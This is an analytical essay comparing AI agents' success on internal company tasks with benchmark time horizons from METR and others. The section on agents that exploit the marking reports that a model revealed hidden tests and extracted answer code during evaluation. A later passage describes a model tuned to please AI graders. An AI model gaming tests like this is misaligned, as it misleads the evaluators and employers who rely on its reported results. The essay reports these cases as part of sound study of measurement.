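In the September post, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have been only answers to an agent's questions, and others corrections to its work.

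If the same were true of October's successes, agents would have completed more than 70% of these tasks with help, compared with 35% without it. This estimate is rough because the two reports cover different months and use somewhat different methods. But it suggests that a firm can get much more from an agent than the agent's unaided success rate implies, if the firm expects its staff to step in.

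OpenAI's researchers evidently get a lot from agents that fail at many tasks. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* also reports that, in a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

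The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to work with a smaller team afterwards. Still, the answers fit the view that firms can gain a lot by reorganizing work around AI that rarely finishes a long task alone.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmarks, and the forecasts based on them, badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google, which published figures for a single period, and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments. METR's time horizons might lead a manager to expect better results than these.

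Naam compares these lengths with horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon typically doubled with every five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were too high by a factor of more than 100.

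Part of this gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to each task, while OpenAI's come from researchers who know their own projects. When Kwa and colleagues tested this difference on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task rated at five hours in METR's suite might therefore take half an hour for a company employee who knows the project.

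Naam accepts that this difference could be as large as tenfold but points out that the gaps are larger still. Dividing OpenAI's gap by ten, however, leaves only a 3.3-fold gap, or about six months of progress at the pace of METR's latest trend, in which horizons double every 3.6 months. This correction assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the project, but the September post mentions only the time "a human" would take.

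The benchmark figure in the comparison is also an estimate. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, 15 times the OpenAI figure. The larger ratio of 33 depends on a rule of thumb still holding for models that were too capable for METR's older suite to measure.

Naam's adjustments raise the OpenAI figure, so they work against Naam's argument. They account for ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers gave the agents, and for faults in the agents' tools. The size of these adjustments matters a lot when measuring 80% success. If 15% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and an agent would need to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon could then stay at a few minutes no matter how much it improved on long tasks.

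Researchers' choices about when to use an agent could have a similar effect. Someone who can do a ten-minute job alone may use an agent only when the job turns out to be awkward, which lowers the success rate on short tasks. They may give an agent a six-hour job only if it looks suitable, which raises the success rate on long ones. Both habits make success appear to fall slowly with task length, and so make the 80% horizon very short compared with the 50% horizon.

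#### Slow growth at 80%, faster growth at 50%

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's other claim, that the 80% horizon inside the company has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. The next table is based on the kind of curve METR fits, drawn through the two success rates for each month. The tasks are assumed to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

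| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length completed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 163% |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 30% |

The October figure for 80% success happens to match Naam's, although it includes no allowance for impossible tasks. It is a long extrapolation, since the shortest tasks used to estimate it take two hours. The 50% figures are much closer to the data. They imply that task length doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the seven-month doubling METR first reported.

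Naam therefore seems right that agents inside OpenAI haven't become much more dependable on short requests. But they improved a lot on tasks of several hours, so their progress on real work hasn't necessarily been slow. The first finding matters to firms that want to stop checking an agent's work, because they need high success rates. Firms that check everything can benefit from the improvement on longer tasks even at lower success rates.

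Completion rates also fell more slowly as tasks got longer than Ord's constant-hazard model predicts. Under that model, an agent that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would complete 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46²), but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. This slower decline matches the pattern in METR's suite, though selective delegation could also have caused it.

### Why clean tests overstate success at work

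According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference. A likely reason, besides the workers' familiarity with their projects, is that a test has to be easy to mark. Witkin quotes METR's explanation that automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Few of the original tasks required an agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, as an analyst must with a director's time.

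These features are part of what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. If the same is true of office work, a clean test overestimates what agents can do today but gives a better estimate of how fast they are improving.

#### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

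In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged the results in two ways. The agent's work passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed the work as a whole, they found nothing that a project could have accepted without changes. Even versions that passed every test lacked things such as adequate documentation or tests of the new code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix one of the versions that passed, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

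That study was small, and the model it tested is now old. In 2026 METR repeated the idea with later agents and with maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. The maintainers reviewed the agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted this estimate because the maintainers also rejected some of the original human solutions.

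This fits Steve Newman's complaint about code that works but leaves the program messy. Agents have had less training in qualities that can't be scored automatically.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, meaning add them to the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that the best models had reached 80.3% by July on SWE-bench Pro, which relies on automatic tests. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard can't account for the whole difference. Still, the FrontierCode score shows that agents now often produce work a maintainer would accept, which METR's first study never found.

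#### Agents that exploit the marking

Agents can also exploit automatic marking. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model found ways to reveal hidden tests and extract code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

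METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible way to predict success in an office, because an agent that games a test at work hasn't done what its employer wanted. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, so the 11.3-hour figure may be too low.

Flawed tests can make scores too low or too high. Before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. Some tests reject correct solutions, which lowers models' scores. Exposure to the tasks in training can raise scores, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of certain problems or their human-written solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training.

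Skill at pleasing graders may even make a model less useful for ordinary work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collects users' reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, most of them negative. He concludes that the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. Users who post their opinions aren't a random sample, but if they are right, a model could improve on almost every benchmark while becoming more frustrating for a director who gives it a vague request.

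### Work that depends on judgement

METR's November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that no program can mark. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently meet a minimum standard and still be useless to the researchers who asked for it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends in this work will remain hard to establish, because each result depends on an expert's opinion and experts are slow and expensive.

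*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) makes a similar comparison in political science, between AI models and the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to choose better questions. The paper also mentions broader analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The results probably depend on how much of the problem the model receives at the start, because choosing among experiments is easier once someone has decided what they are for.

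OpenAI's researchers mostly describe the same division of labour. According to the September post, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Staff told the company that people had supplied all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

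For the sales report, this would mean an agent could choose a good way to compare regions but might not notice that the director should be asking about a discontinued product.

### From AI research to ordinary offices

Anthropic's internal records, like OpenAI's, show that people are still needed. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance, not through independent AI contributions. In informal polls, employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak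 evidence.

Agents should be more successful in an AI company than in a sales department because the AI company's researchers understand them better than almost anyone, can use models before the public does, and work in code that an agent can run. AI companies also spend far more on agents than most offices could. At $2,400 a day, one researcher's agents would cost $600,000 at list prices over a year of 250 working days, which is several times the salary of most analysts.

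AI research may be harder than office work, however. Researchers build new systems, while an analyst produces much the same report every quarter and can show an agent the last one. OpenAI's success rates are also higher for communication and analysis than for engineering, which suggests that an average dominated by engineering could be too low for an office. AI research is a reasonable guide to how agents cope with vague requests and missing context, but a poor guide to the exact success rate an office should expect.

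Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a much wider range of occupations. For the January 2026 report, Claude reviewed samples of its own past conversations, judging whether it had succeeded and estimating how long a person would have needed. When customers' software sent tasks to Claude directly, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours, passing 50% at around 3.5 hours. In the Claude app, where people talk to the model, the success rate didn't fall to 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours.

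Much of this difference probably comes from people's help. Someone using the app can divide a long task into smaller ones, correct a misunderstanding after the first draft and drop approaches that aren't working. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle. The lower figure is therefore closer to what an agent could do alone, and the higher one to what a person and a model can do together.

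The index has a more serious version of the weakness in OpenAI's classifier. Claude rates only the conversation, so the rating can't reflect whether the director accepted the report or later found an error in it. The conversations also date from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

OpenAI's published success rates cover tasks that take people up to eight hours, a tenth of the time an analyst needs for a two-week report. Extending the curves from its March and October rates to 80 hours gives success rates of about 1% and 9%, respectively. These estimates could be far off, because the curves may not keep their shape over a tenfold increase in length. They would also apply to an agent working alone, but OpenAI's researchers seldom leave an agent alone for that long.
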